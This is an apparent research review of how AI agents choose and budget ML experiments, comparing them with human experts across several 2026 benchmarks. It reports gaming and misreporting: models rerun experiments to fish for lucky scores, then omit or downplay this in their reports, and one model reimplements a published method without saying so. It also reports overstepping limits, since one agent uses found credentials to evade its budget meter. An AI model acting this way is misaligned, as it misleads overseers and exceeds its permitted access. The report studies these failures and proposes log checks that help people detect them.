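The language model is instructed to choose the candidate likely to lead to the best score after several more rounds of work, so a promising idea with a small bug can still be chosen. In a second version of the method, an agent first runs pilot experiments on a GPU for about five minutes, and the language model receives the results before it chooses. The pilots are shortened versions of the candidates, trained for fewer passes or on part of the data. This version picks a candidate at random when the agent is only fixing a bug.

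The test used 20 text and tabular tasks from AIRS-Bench, with ten seeds per task and 24 hours on one H200 processor for each run. That is 4,800 GPU-hours for each method, nearly half of the invented team's budget. The same model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote the candidates and judged them. If $s$ is the result on a task, its score is

$$\frac{\phi(s)-\phi(s_{\min})}{\phi(s_{\text{pub}})-\phi(s_{\min})},\qquad \phi(s)=-\log_{10}|s-s_{\text{opt}}|$$

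where $s_{\min}$ is the worst result of any agent, $s_{\text{pub}}$ the best published result and $s_{\text{opt}}$ a perfect one. Matching the best published result therefore scores 1. Because of the logarithm, cutting an error rate from 10 to 1 percent counts as much as cutting it from 1 to 0.1 percent.

| How the agent chooses among 15 candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random (unguided) | 0.684 |
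| Tournament, reasoning only | 0.711 |
| Tournament with pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Runs all 15, keeps the best on validation data | 0.748 |
| Runs all 15, keeps the best on test data | 0.759 |

The last two rows are ceilings, not practical methods, because Foster and colleagues counted only the chosen candidate's running time. Reasoning alone closed 42 percent of the gap between choosing at random and always picking the candidate with the best validation score, and pilots closed 70 percent. That gap is only 0.064, so this agent may need better candidates as much as better choices.

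The reasoning-only version reached the unguided agent's 24-hour score in 14.9 hours, and the version with pilots reached it in 15.5. These times exclude the language model's reasoning, which took only 0.66 hours in a full run of the reasoning-only version. Pilots slowed the agent down at first but helped later, so they are a poor choice for a very short project.

Both methods' advantages over unguided runs are only just statistically significant. On a randomly chosen task, a run with the reasoning-only tournament beats an unguided run 59.2 percent of the time, and a run with pilots does so 59.1 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence intervals start at 50.7 and 50.2 percent. The two win rates are almost the same, so the case for adding pilots to reasoning is weaker than the average scores suggest. The experiment also covers only one agent, one model and one benchmark.

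### Why the model ranks candidates instead of predicting scores

In early trials, Foster and colleagues found that language models were unreliable at predicting a program's score. Ranking programs is easier, and the agent only needs the ranking to decide what to run. For example, a model may correctly predict that one pretrained network usually beats another on short texts, but not whether the accuracy will be 81 or 88 percent.

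But a ranking doesn't show whether even the best candidate is worth running, so the agent will run one of its 15 candidates even if all of them are poor. It also can't work out the value of information without some idea of the size of the gain. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a partial solution in an agent for recommender systems. Rules written by people determine what type of work comes next, such as following up an earlier result or combining two of them. The agent then designs a specific experiment, or defers if the evidence doesn't support one.

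To measure how often the rankings are right, Foster and colleagues tested them on 1,000 pairs of candidates from earlier runs on 40 other tasks. They counted a ranking as correct if the higher-ranked candidate eventually led to the better test score.

| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning only | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning only | 67.4% |
| Majority vote of the three | 68.0% |
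| Claude Opus 4.8 after reading all three models' reasoning | 69.4% |
| GPT-5 with 5 minutes of pilots | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 with 30 minutes of pilots | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 with 4 hours of pilots | 84.0% |

Five minutes of experiments helped much more than consulting extra models. These percentages are somewhat inflated because the test left out near-ties. The earlier runs had also concentrated on candidates with good early scores, giving those candidates more chances to lead to a good result.

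Pilots were more reliable when they used all the training data, and much less reliable when they dropped the learning-rate schedule or simplified the data augmentation (altered copies of training examples), since the full programs often depended on those details. When the models cited at least five earlier scores in their written reasoning, their judgments were right 81 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent when they cited none. Part of that difference may arise because well-explored tasks are easier to judge, but it is still a good reason to record failures. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, which submitted about 150 jobs over ten weeks, removed rejected changes from its code but kept them in its log.

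### Dividing effort as the budget runs down

A tournament chooses among changes to one parent, but the agent also has to decide which line of research to continue. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, base that decision on how much of the budget is left. Their tree contains written research plans. One agent writes the plans and suggests up to three variations on each plan it has tested, and a second agent carries them out. The system picks a branch with a probability proportional to

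$$Q^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\min\!\left(\frac{1}{r},\,10\right)$$

where $Q$ is the average score of the plans tested so far in that branch and $r$ is the fraction of the budget that remains. For an untested plan, the formula combines its parent's average with the planning agent's own estimate. Suppose one branch averages 0.6 and another 0.5:

| Budget left | $\alpha$ | Chance of picking the better branch |
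|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 55% |
| 50% | 2 | 59% |
| 20% | 5 | 71% |
| 10% or less | 10 | 86% |

Early on, the system explores widely because it still has time to use what it learns. Near the end, it concentrates on the branch that has done best. AdaptiveSearch instead starts narrow and broadens its search when progress stalls. An agent could combine the two by broadening its search when it stalls and still narrowing it before the budget runs out.

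On 12 tasks that ask an agent to rediscover published AI findings, PrimeScientist averaged 0.774 with 13 attempts per task, and Autoresearch averaged 0.702 with 27. On eight code-optimization tasks, PrimeScientist scored 0.482 and Autoresearch scored 0.443, but a single task accounts for the difference. On four data-science competitions, each system won two. Each system searched only once per task, and these figures use the best score it found, so luck inflates them all. In a repeat with a smaller model and three searches on each of six optimization tasks, the two systems' scores were equal to three decimal places, and PrimeScientist made 24 percent fewer attempts.

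Yu and colleagues gave both systems the same number of tokens, not the same number of GPU-hours. Planning took 38 percent of PrimeScientist's tokens in one breakdown, so it was bound to make fewer attempts. Spending tokens on planning is still worthwhile for a team short of compute, because it doesn't occupy the processors that run the team's experiments.

The evidence for the budget formula itself is weaker. With everything else unchanged, it averaged 0.598 on eight tasks, compared with 0.563 for always taking the best branch and 0.546 for choosing at random. In another test, the average was 0.502 with $\alpha$ fixed at 0, 0.452 at 3 and 0.507 at 10, compared with 0.537 when $\alpha$ changed. It would be odd for a moderate setting to be worse than both extremes, so chance probably explains a good part of these differences.

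### Charging agents for data, training and tests

An agent with its own budget also has to divide it among different kinds of work. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a single account to pay for all of them. The agent's task is to improve a small language model, by retraining it or by rewriting the software through which it uses tools. The agent has no GPU. It uses separate services to buy training runs, tests of the result, and training examples generated by a stronger model. Each service checks the balance before doing the work and deducts the cost afterwards. The agent can look up its balance at any time, and if the money runs out, the system stops any training in progress.

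Six agents each had $500 for each of five benchmarks and were scored on the average share of the gap to a perfect score that they closed. Claude Opus 5 did best, closing 48 percent and spending $1,910 of its $2,500. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash closed 43 percent for $1,096. GPT-6 Sol closed 21 percent and spent only $162, and on two benchmarks it submitted a system without completing any test of it. Spending too little on tests can therefore be as harmful as wasting money on training.

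Raising the budget had mixed effects on scores. Meng and colleagues repeated four runs with a $1,000 budget, and three scores rose, two of them by less than 0.03. In the fourth run, Opus 5 spent nearly twice as much as before and scored 0.06 lower. None of the runs used its full budget, so they ended because the agents chose to stop.

One agent, Opus 5, also got around the meter. It found the credentials for its own model in its workspace, used them to send requests and checked that its balance hadn't changed. A monitoring system detected this, and the researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests worth about six cents. A budget gives an agent no reason to conserve resources that the meter doesn't cover.

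### Settings to choose before launch

The agent should normally be able to see its budget. In the benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, it can check the total at any time and sees how many GPU-hours each finished experiment used. In their pilots, Foster and colleagues told the agent it had 45 minutes when it had five, because otherwise it stopped too early, and this improved its accuracy. But a false budget would be risky for a whole project because the agent couldn't plan its later experiments. Requiring a minimum amount of testing before the agent can submit is a safer way to keep it from stopping early.

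An agent that knows its compute budget may still use it poorly. *ComputeWise* (2026) tested eight models on a simulated GPU and found that only 52 percent of their GPU time went to work needed for the answer. Asking the models to finish faster, telling them to keep every GPU busy or giving them a job scheduler didn't solve the problem. The stopping rules from the earlier section should therefore be built into the software that runs the jobs as well as the agent's instructions.

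The number of candidates per step can be fairly large, because candidates that are never run use no training compute. If candidate quality is normally distributed and a judge ranks 67 percent of pairs correctly, the candidate it ranks first will be about 0.5 standard deviations better than average when there are 4 candidates, about 0.9 when there are 15, and about 1.2 when there are 64. The benefit is smaller if the candidates are minor variations on one idea.

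Suppose the invented team's agents wrote 640 proposals instead of 64, and a judge with that accuracy picked the best 64 for screening. The average proposal entering the first round would then save about 800 GPU-hours in production instead of wasting 1,000, and the round would use no more compute than before. The judge may well be less accurate on changes to a well-tuned recipe, where the differences are small, so the team should first test it on past proposals whose results it knows.

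Pilots are worthwhile when they take much less compute than a full run and the judge is unsure. Lengthening pilots from five minutes to four hours used 48 times as much compute and raised accuracy by less than six points. For the hypothetical team, a 20-hour run is a pilot for a 1,000-hour one. The team could let agents run pilots freely up to a fixed share of their allowance, and skip them for bug fixes, as Foster and colleagues did.

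The last setting is protection against overfitting, which here means choosing versions that do well only on the validation data. Earlier agents often chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, and their test results could get worse as the search went on. *AIRA_2* (2026) replaced this with a hidden evaluation that scores every candidate the same way, and the decline disappeared. The remaining gap between validation and test scores came from noise rather than memorization, although overfitting could return with more compute.

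Small validation sets are risky even without overfitting. In one RSIGym run, the model Qwen3.8-27B tried to improve itself and chose a version that raised its score on six tasks from 0.58 to 0.75. On all 37 tasks, the new version scored 0.563 and the original 0.567. The agent should rescore its leading candidates on new tasks before choosing one.

Keeping test data hidden from agents doesn't stop them from neglecting a quality that the score leaves out. In the medical tests, Autoresearch and Codex beat simple baseline models on the main score, but their predicted probabilities were about three times as far from the true frequencies as the baselines' were. When Zhou and colleagues added that error to the stated goal on one diabetes task, the average error over all four agents fell from 0.172 to 0.016, and the agents distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients about as well as before. The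 invented team should likewise include everything it cares about in the score, such as training stability and the cost of serving the model, and reserve one body of text, never shown to its agents, for the final comparison.

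## How well AI agents choose experiments compared with human experts

Most of those tests compared agents with each other. Two studies from October 2026 compared agents with skilled people, and their results seem to conflict. In one, the best model needed less than half as much compute as the best human experts. In the other, agents with 75 times as much compute per attempt achieved at most 15 percent of the gain from a method that people had invented.

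### How TasteVal separates judgment from coding

The first study is TasteVal, the benchmark behind the compute multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn call the person or model they are testing the Researcher and the separate AI system that writes the code the Coder. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it doesn't know whether it is working for a person or a model. Every experiment goes through the same steps:

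1. The Researcher describes the experiment in words.
2. A monitoring model sends the description back if it is too vague to carry out or dictates how to write the code.
3. The Coder runs the experiment on one H100 and scores the result on validation data and on hidden test data.
4. The Coder reports the validation score and other measurements, without interpreting them or suggesting what to try next.
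5. The Researcher reads the report and designs the next experiment.

An attempt ends after 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours of elapsed time. Thinking uses no GPU-hours, so a model can reason between runs for as long as the elapsed-time limit allows.

The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data, training and fine-tuning language models, modeling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that future models can't learn the answers, but they published another task that they had left out of the benchmark. In it, the Researcher chooses 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages, aiming for the lowest average loss across them. Mandarin has about 1.5 billion tokens and Zulu only 12 million, but they count equally in the average. The Researcher therefore has to decide which pages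 to filter out and how often to repeat the Zulu text.

The human results came from 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant research before starting. They used the same Coder and had the same budgets as the models, but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each of the 20 models made six attempts per task, so the comparison is between a model's typical attempt and the best of about three human attempts.

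### Measuring judgment in GPU-hours

Two attempts rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at $s$, the lower of the two final scores:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{GPU-hours the expert needs to reach } s}{\text{GPU-hours the model needs to reach } s}$$

A score of 0 represents a deliberately weak starting solution, and 1 represents the expert's result. In the paper's example, the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 GPU-hours, while the model reaches 1 after 20 GPU-hours and finishes at 1.5. The compute multiplier counts the weaker attempt as having used its whole budget, so the model's compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. Its performance multiplier, which compares only the final scores, is 1.5.

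The same formula applies when the model is weaker than the expert. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the expert needed about 7 percent of the budget, or less than three GPU-hours, to match o1's final score. The average over tasks is geometric, so a model that is twice as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another has an average multiplier of 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Performance multiplier |
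|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best human expert | 1 | | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31 to 1.09 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
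| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval is above 1. The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude from task to task, and there are only eight tasks. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the tasks, but scoring all models on the other seven barely changes their results.

Taken literally, a multiplier of 2.3 would mean that the hypothetical team could get as much from 10,000 GPU-hours as it would from 23,000 with the best expert in charge. But the team runs many experiments at once, and TasteVal doesn't test that situation.

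Opus 5.5 also cost far less, at $282 per attempt compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPU time accounts for only about $100 of either figure, so nearly all the saving is in labor. A team could run 32 agent attempts for the price of one expert attempt, but they would use 1,280 GPU-hours instead of 40.

### Why efficiency rose faster than final scores

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Before that, it doubled every 14 months. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

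Both trends can hold because scores rise slowly with compute. Suppose an expert's score grows in proportion to the fifth root of the GPU-hours used. A researcher who is twice as efficient gets as much from 40 GPU-hours as the expert would from 80, but scores only 15 percent higher, since $2^{1/5}$ is about 1.15. Doubling the final score therefore takes five doublings of efficiency, or 15 months at three months per doubling, which almost exactly matches the trend in final scores. Individual models roughly fit this pattern too. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold and the performance multiplier rose by about 60 percent.

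The shape of the curve may also explain part of the acceleration. An expert's score usually rises quickly with compute at first and then levels off. Early models finished at scores the expert reached within a few GPU-hours, when a slightly better score took little extra compute. Recent models finish on the flat part, where the same gain takes many GPU-hours. Steady progress in scores would therefore look like accelerating progress in efficiency. The efficiency figure is still the relevant one for a team short of compute, but it doesn't mean the models' solutions are improving at the same pace.

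### Extra thinking and a hidden score

Since thinking uses no GPU-hours, Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether more of it would help. They modified Opus 5.0's software so that the model couldn't sit idle during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens. It became 1.38 times as efficient, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no improvement, and the total cost rose by 53 percent. With the extra thinking, the model often wrote down a numerical prediction before a run, listed the conditions under which it would stop the run early, and searched the literature more widely. A team could require its agents to do these things.

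In another test, the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and got no validation data. On four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts had worked with the scoring rule, so the lower figures probably understate how the models would compare with people who also lacked it.

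Both models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often chose public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and scores on that part often predicted the hidden score poorly. Outside a benchmark, researchers usually have to build such tests themselves.

### Predicting results before the run

An agent that could accurately predict an experiment's result wouldn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from four tasks, given each experiment's description and the earlier results in the same attempt. They divided each prediction error by the average change between consecutive scores up to that point.

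| Forecast | Average scaled error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last score | 0.61 |
| Repeat the best score so far | 0.56 |
| Best models, approximately | 0.41 |
| Perfect forecast, limited only by noise | 0.21 |

The last row is an estimate from rerunning 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds. The best models have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and a perfect forecast. If scores usually change by 0.01 from one experiment to the next, these models' predictions are off by about 0.004. That is accurate enough to justify skipping an experiment that looks certain to do badly, but not to choose between two close candidates, where a test is most valuable.

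Models' forecasts are improving slowly, with the error falling by about 0.05 a year. At that pace, models would close 90 percent of the gap around October 2030. Their efficiency in choosing experiments has improved much faster, so accurate numerical forecasts are probably not the main reason for that improvement. Foster and colleagues found that models can often rank candidates without predicting their scores well.

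### Familiar ingredients and unrepeated runs

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model search the literature to classify 540 final submissions by 18 models. Some only tuned a known recipe, some combined published components, and some changed the structure of a component. None contained an entirely new component, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful tenth of attempts.

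The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 percent were tuned recipes, 72 percent were combinations and 8 percent contained a modified component. This shows that good scores on these tasks don't require invention, so TasteVal provides little evidence about whether experts or AI agents would be better at it.

The experts treated noise more carefully than Fable 5.1. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest of them measured the variation between repeated runs in their first experiment, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a new seed. It also packed several training runs into one experiment and seldom gave up on an idea halfway, canceling 0.6 experiments per attempt compared with 5.4 for the experts.

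Fable 5.1 did well despite these habits, probably because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their quick scoring and low noise. The invented team can't count on such conditions, because its seed noise may be as large as the effect it is looking for.

### Trying to invent a training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report on InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can discover a new method. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique from a recent paper by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which hadn't seen the paper, had to develop a new technique that improved on a strong baseline. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

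On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. But its method slowed training considerably, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times and excluded gains from reruns. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Both models inflated their reported results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and used the scores that were highest by luck. Both recognized in their transcripts that this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Agents can therefore fail by repeating runs to exploit noise, as they did here, or by seldom repeating them to measure it, as in TasteVal.

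Carrying out a good idea was evidently part of the difficulty for the agents. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing the method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's full text.

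### Good ideas and weak tests

Many research questions have no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions. The questions were how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect changes in the tabular data that a model receives. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate GPU budget to write a paper on each. The original researchers graded the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

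The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments, repaired broken machines and surveyed the literature. Their first hypotheses were good, and similar to those the researchers had started with. But the agents tested these on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and dropped them after weak results. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the intended kind could exist.

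To see how this can happen, suppose an idea's real benefit equals one standard deviation of the noise, and the agent compares one run of the idea with one run of the baseline. The result will be statistically significant only about one time in ten. If the agent tests six equally good ideas this way, each with its own baseline run, and drops every one that isn't significant, it has an even chance of dropping all six. Both agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so weak tests eliminated the best ideas first.

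Both agents had enough resources for better tests, since they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues also gave them an AI reviewer, which never recommended accepting a draft and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, instead of designing a stronger experiment or going back to an earlier idea.

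GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the project on tables with different software and made the opposite mistake with its budget. It spent all $3,000 in a little over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left when it began to scale up a candidate. It found a real dataset with the right kind of change, but its tests were still too weak.

The sample was only two projects, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit something, which may have pushed them toward a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team publicly doubt that runaway self-improvement is close. Unlike Owen and Bye, they found no significant cheating, perhaps because an open question has no score to inflate.

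### Older agents on published problems

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five award-winning or highlighted papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method, and kept the data, baselines and scoring code. A GPT-5 agent tried each problem three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the strongest baseline in one of the 15 attempts. In that attempt, it also beat the paper's method on the average of two measures, though it scored below the baseline on one of them.

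GPT-5 is an old model, with a multiplier of 0.12 on TasteVal, so its success rate is a poor guide to current agents, but the reasons for its failures are more useful. When Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the main idea of the missing method, it still fell short, as in InnovationEval. Doubling the time and money for its best attempts didn't help either. On a problem about learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, more than 20 attempts produced methods with different names that all combined the same two techniques.

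Some agents made more basic mistakes in monitoring their jobs. An agent using Claude Opus 4.5 watched a training job for eight hours after its log had stopped changing. It noticed the old timestamp but decided that the output was probably delayed. Another agent ran three jobs in parallel, took their empty logs as a sign of failure, and canceled all three after 52 minutes.

### Judging proposals without running them

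Unlike TasteVal, Anthropic's TASTE benchmark measures how often a model agrees with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals they prefer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had the researchers compare pairs of proposals and discuss their disagreements, then kept only the judgments that the researchers felt strongly about. On the resulting 92 pairs, an experienced researcher would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77 percent of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time.

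With 92 pairs, the model's figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so Fable 5 did only slightly better than guessing. The human figure is higher than the 63 to 71 percent agreement among ALMA's panels after discussion, but Baig and colleagues had removed the uncertain cases. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objects that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also can't show who was right, because it compares the model with researchers' preferences, not with the projects' results.

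A team that wants to use a model as a first filter can also test it on SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which contains 1,099 real research proposals labeled for the soundness of their methods, based on reviewers' assessments. Experts separately judged 327 of them from the proposal alone.

### Why the tests disagree

Agents do best when they get a clear score quickly. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a task that suits them, training an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy as fast as possible. Claude Fable 5, which made no progress in InnovationEval, beat the record of 1.98 seconds, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't. When a run takes two seconds, 100 repeats take less than four minutes, so an agent can try many ideas without being good at predicting which will work.

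TasteVal has slower runs but is still a task of this kind. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and changed little else, the multiplier fell by about half, which is the most direct evidence that feedback matters. A clear score isn't enough, though. InnovationEval also had one, but the agents needed a new method, and each had to work through long training runs with noisy results.

The human standard also differs between studies. TasteVal's experts had the same 40 GPU-hours as the models. In the other studies, agents had to match published or conference-ready research, which is selected from projects that worked. Many human teams would also fail to produce a method as good as SDPO with 3,000 GPU-hours, and Owen and Bye didn't test any human teams. Their result shows that agents can't yet do this reliably, but it doesn't show how far agents are behind a typical researcher.

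Another difference is the age of the models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5 also scored below the best expert on TasteVal. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. But age can't explain everything, because GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 scored above the best expert on TasteVal and still fell short of SDPO, even though they had probably read the paper.

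The gap may be closing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and development, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. For now, an agent's record at tuning recipes is weak evidence that it can pursue an open question, but an agent that fails at open questions may still be worth using to tune recipes.

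### Checks on an agent's experiment log

Most of these failures leave traces in the log, so a team can look for them before it acts on an agent's conclusions.

| Warning sign | What to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A claimed gain with no repeated baseline | Whether the gain is larger than the measured seed noise | Repeat the baseline, then the winner |
| Several nearly identical runs behind one score | How many times the agent ran each recipe, including runs it didn't report | Use the average of all of them |
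| "No effect" after a small test | The smallest gain the test could have detected | Record the idea as unresolved if a smaller gain would be useful |
| Only synthetic or hand-picked data | Which data each conclusion depends on | Test on realistic data before dropping or adopting the idea |
| Many methods with new names | What each one does, described without its name | Require a different mechanism |
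| A log that has stopped changing | The time of the last completed training step | Stop or restart the job automatically |
| Criticism followed only by caveats | Whether any later experiment addresses each objection | Run that experiment or return to an earlier idea |
| Money left at the end, or gone before the main test | Spending at each stage compared with the plan | Reserve compute for the main test and reopen good ideas |

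The second and third checks need a little arithmetic. With the seed noise of 0.0082 used earlier, the best of eight runs of a useless change will, on average, show a loss about 0.012 lower than a well-measured baseline. At the exchange rate between loss and compute used earlier, that would look like a saving of about 9,000 GPU-hours in the production run, though there is no real saving. The log therefore has to include every run, and the software that starts the jobs should write it, since the agent may leave some out.

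For the third check, the agent can use the earlier formula for the number of seeds in reverse, to calculate the smallest improvement a test can reliably detect. With one run of each recipe, that is about four times the seed noise, or 0.033. The invented team expects its whole combined recipe to improve the loss by about 0.018, so finding no effect in a single pair of runs would be weak evidence against even that improvement. The agent should do this calculation before the run, while it can still choose a larger test.

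Software can do some of the other checks continuously. If the invented team watched a dead job for eight hours on its 64 GPUs, it would waste 512 GPU-hours, and a simple alarm would prevent most of that. Judging whether two methods are really the same, or whether an experiment answers an objection, takes a capable reader. Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 5.5 examine the transcripts and logs of every attempt for rule-breaking, then confirmed each flagged case by hand. This saves a great deal of reading, but the model may miss cases, so someone should also read a few randomly chosen logs in full.

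## Which choices people keep and which pass to AI systems

Reading an agent's log takes a researcher's time, so a team can't check every decision its agents make and has to settle which ones the agents can make alone. Choosing experiments involves at least five decisions: which problem to work on, what counts as success, which experiment to run next, when to give up on an approach, and how much compute to give each direction.

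### Who decides now

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It also announced that its agents had reached the level of a research intern, able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The very small share of high-level planning in the agents' output is weak evidence about who decides, because a decision that redirects a team for months may take only a sentence to write.

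Anthropic similarly says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that people still have better judgment about what is worth studying, whether to believe a result and when to abandon an approach. The April project on weak supervisors divided the work the same way, with people choosing the problem and agents choosing the experiments.

| Choice | Who mostly makes it now | When a mistake shows |
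|---|---|---|
| Which problem to work on | People | Months or years later |
| What counts as success | People | When a high score doesn't carry over to the real model |
| Which experiment comes next | Agents, within a problem that people have set | Hours or days later |
| When to give up on an approach | People for whole directions, agents or software for single runs | Often never, because nobody continues the abandoned work |
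| How much compute a direction gets | People | At the end of the project, if at all |

Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to company figures that Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share along with how well people oversee agents and how companies allocate compute. The share doesn't show who makes which choices, because an agent could lead a quarter of the work without choosing any of the problems.

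Anthropic also tested research judgment more directly. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64 percent.

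These were moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. At those rates, a model would beat the researcher more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researcher's moves were bad ones. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess where they would have led. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is good evidence of improvement, but the test does not justify letting a model overrule a researcher by default. A model is more useful as a second opinion when a project is stuck.

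### Taste as a stock of experience

One view of research taste is that it comes from long experience of experiments, so it will stay scarce even when reasoning is cheap. On this view, taste is a stock, like capital. Researchers add to it by observing experiments, and it loses value as the field moves away from what they learned. A simple way to write this is

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=eX-\delta T$$

where $T$ is taste, $X$ is the number of experiments a researcher observes each year, $e$ is how much the researcher learns from each, and $\delta$ is the rate at which old lessons go out of date. Taste settles at $eX/\delta$. If a person follows 200 experiments a year and $\delta$ is 0.5, the stock levels off at 400 experiments' worth of lessons. If the field starts to move twice as fast, the same person ends up with 200.

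In the model, even a brilliant newcomer needs results to learn from, but this doesn't imply that people will keep their advantage over AI systems. Copies of an agent can share what they observe. A system that read the logs of 20,000 experiments a year would build up a stock of 4,000, even if it learned only a tenth as much from each as a person does. Whether people keep their advantage therefore depends mainly on how much AI systems learn from each result and whether a company keeps logs good enough to learn from.

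The evidence so far is mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best experts on TasteVal's unpublished tasks, so what it learned from published research must carry over to new problems of a familiar kind. But Claude Fable 5 did little better than guessing at predicting which safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. That skill may be hard to learn from published papers, because they describe the projects people chose and rarely the ones they turned down.

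### If judgment becomes cheap too

The opposing view is that choosing experiments is cognitive labor like any other, and that AI systems will make it abundant, as they did with coding, leaving compute as the scarce input. Anthropic considers this possible and suggests taste may be "just another AI capability" that models fail at for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. It also argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well.

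TasteVal supports this view for narrow problems, where the leading models already cost far less than experts and are quickly becoming more efficient. But Anthropic's experience suggests that judgment is still scarce across a whole company. Its employees now produce far more ideas and tools than they can pursue, and human code review has become a bottleneck.

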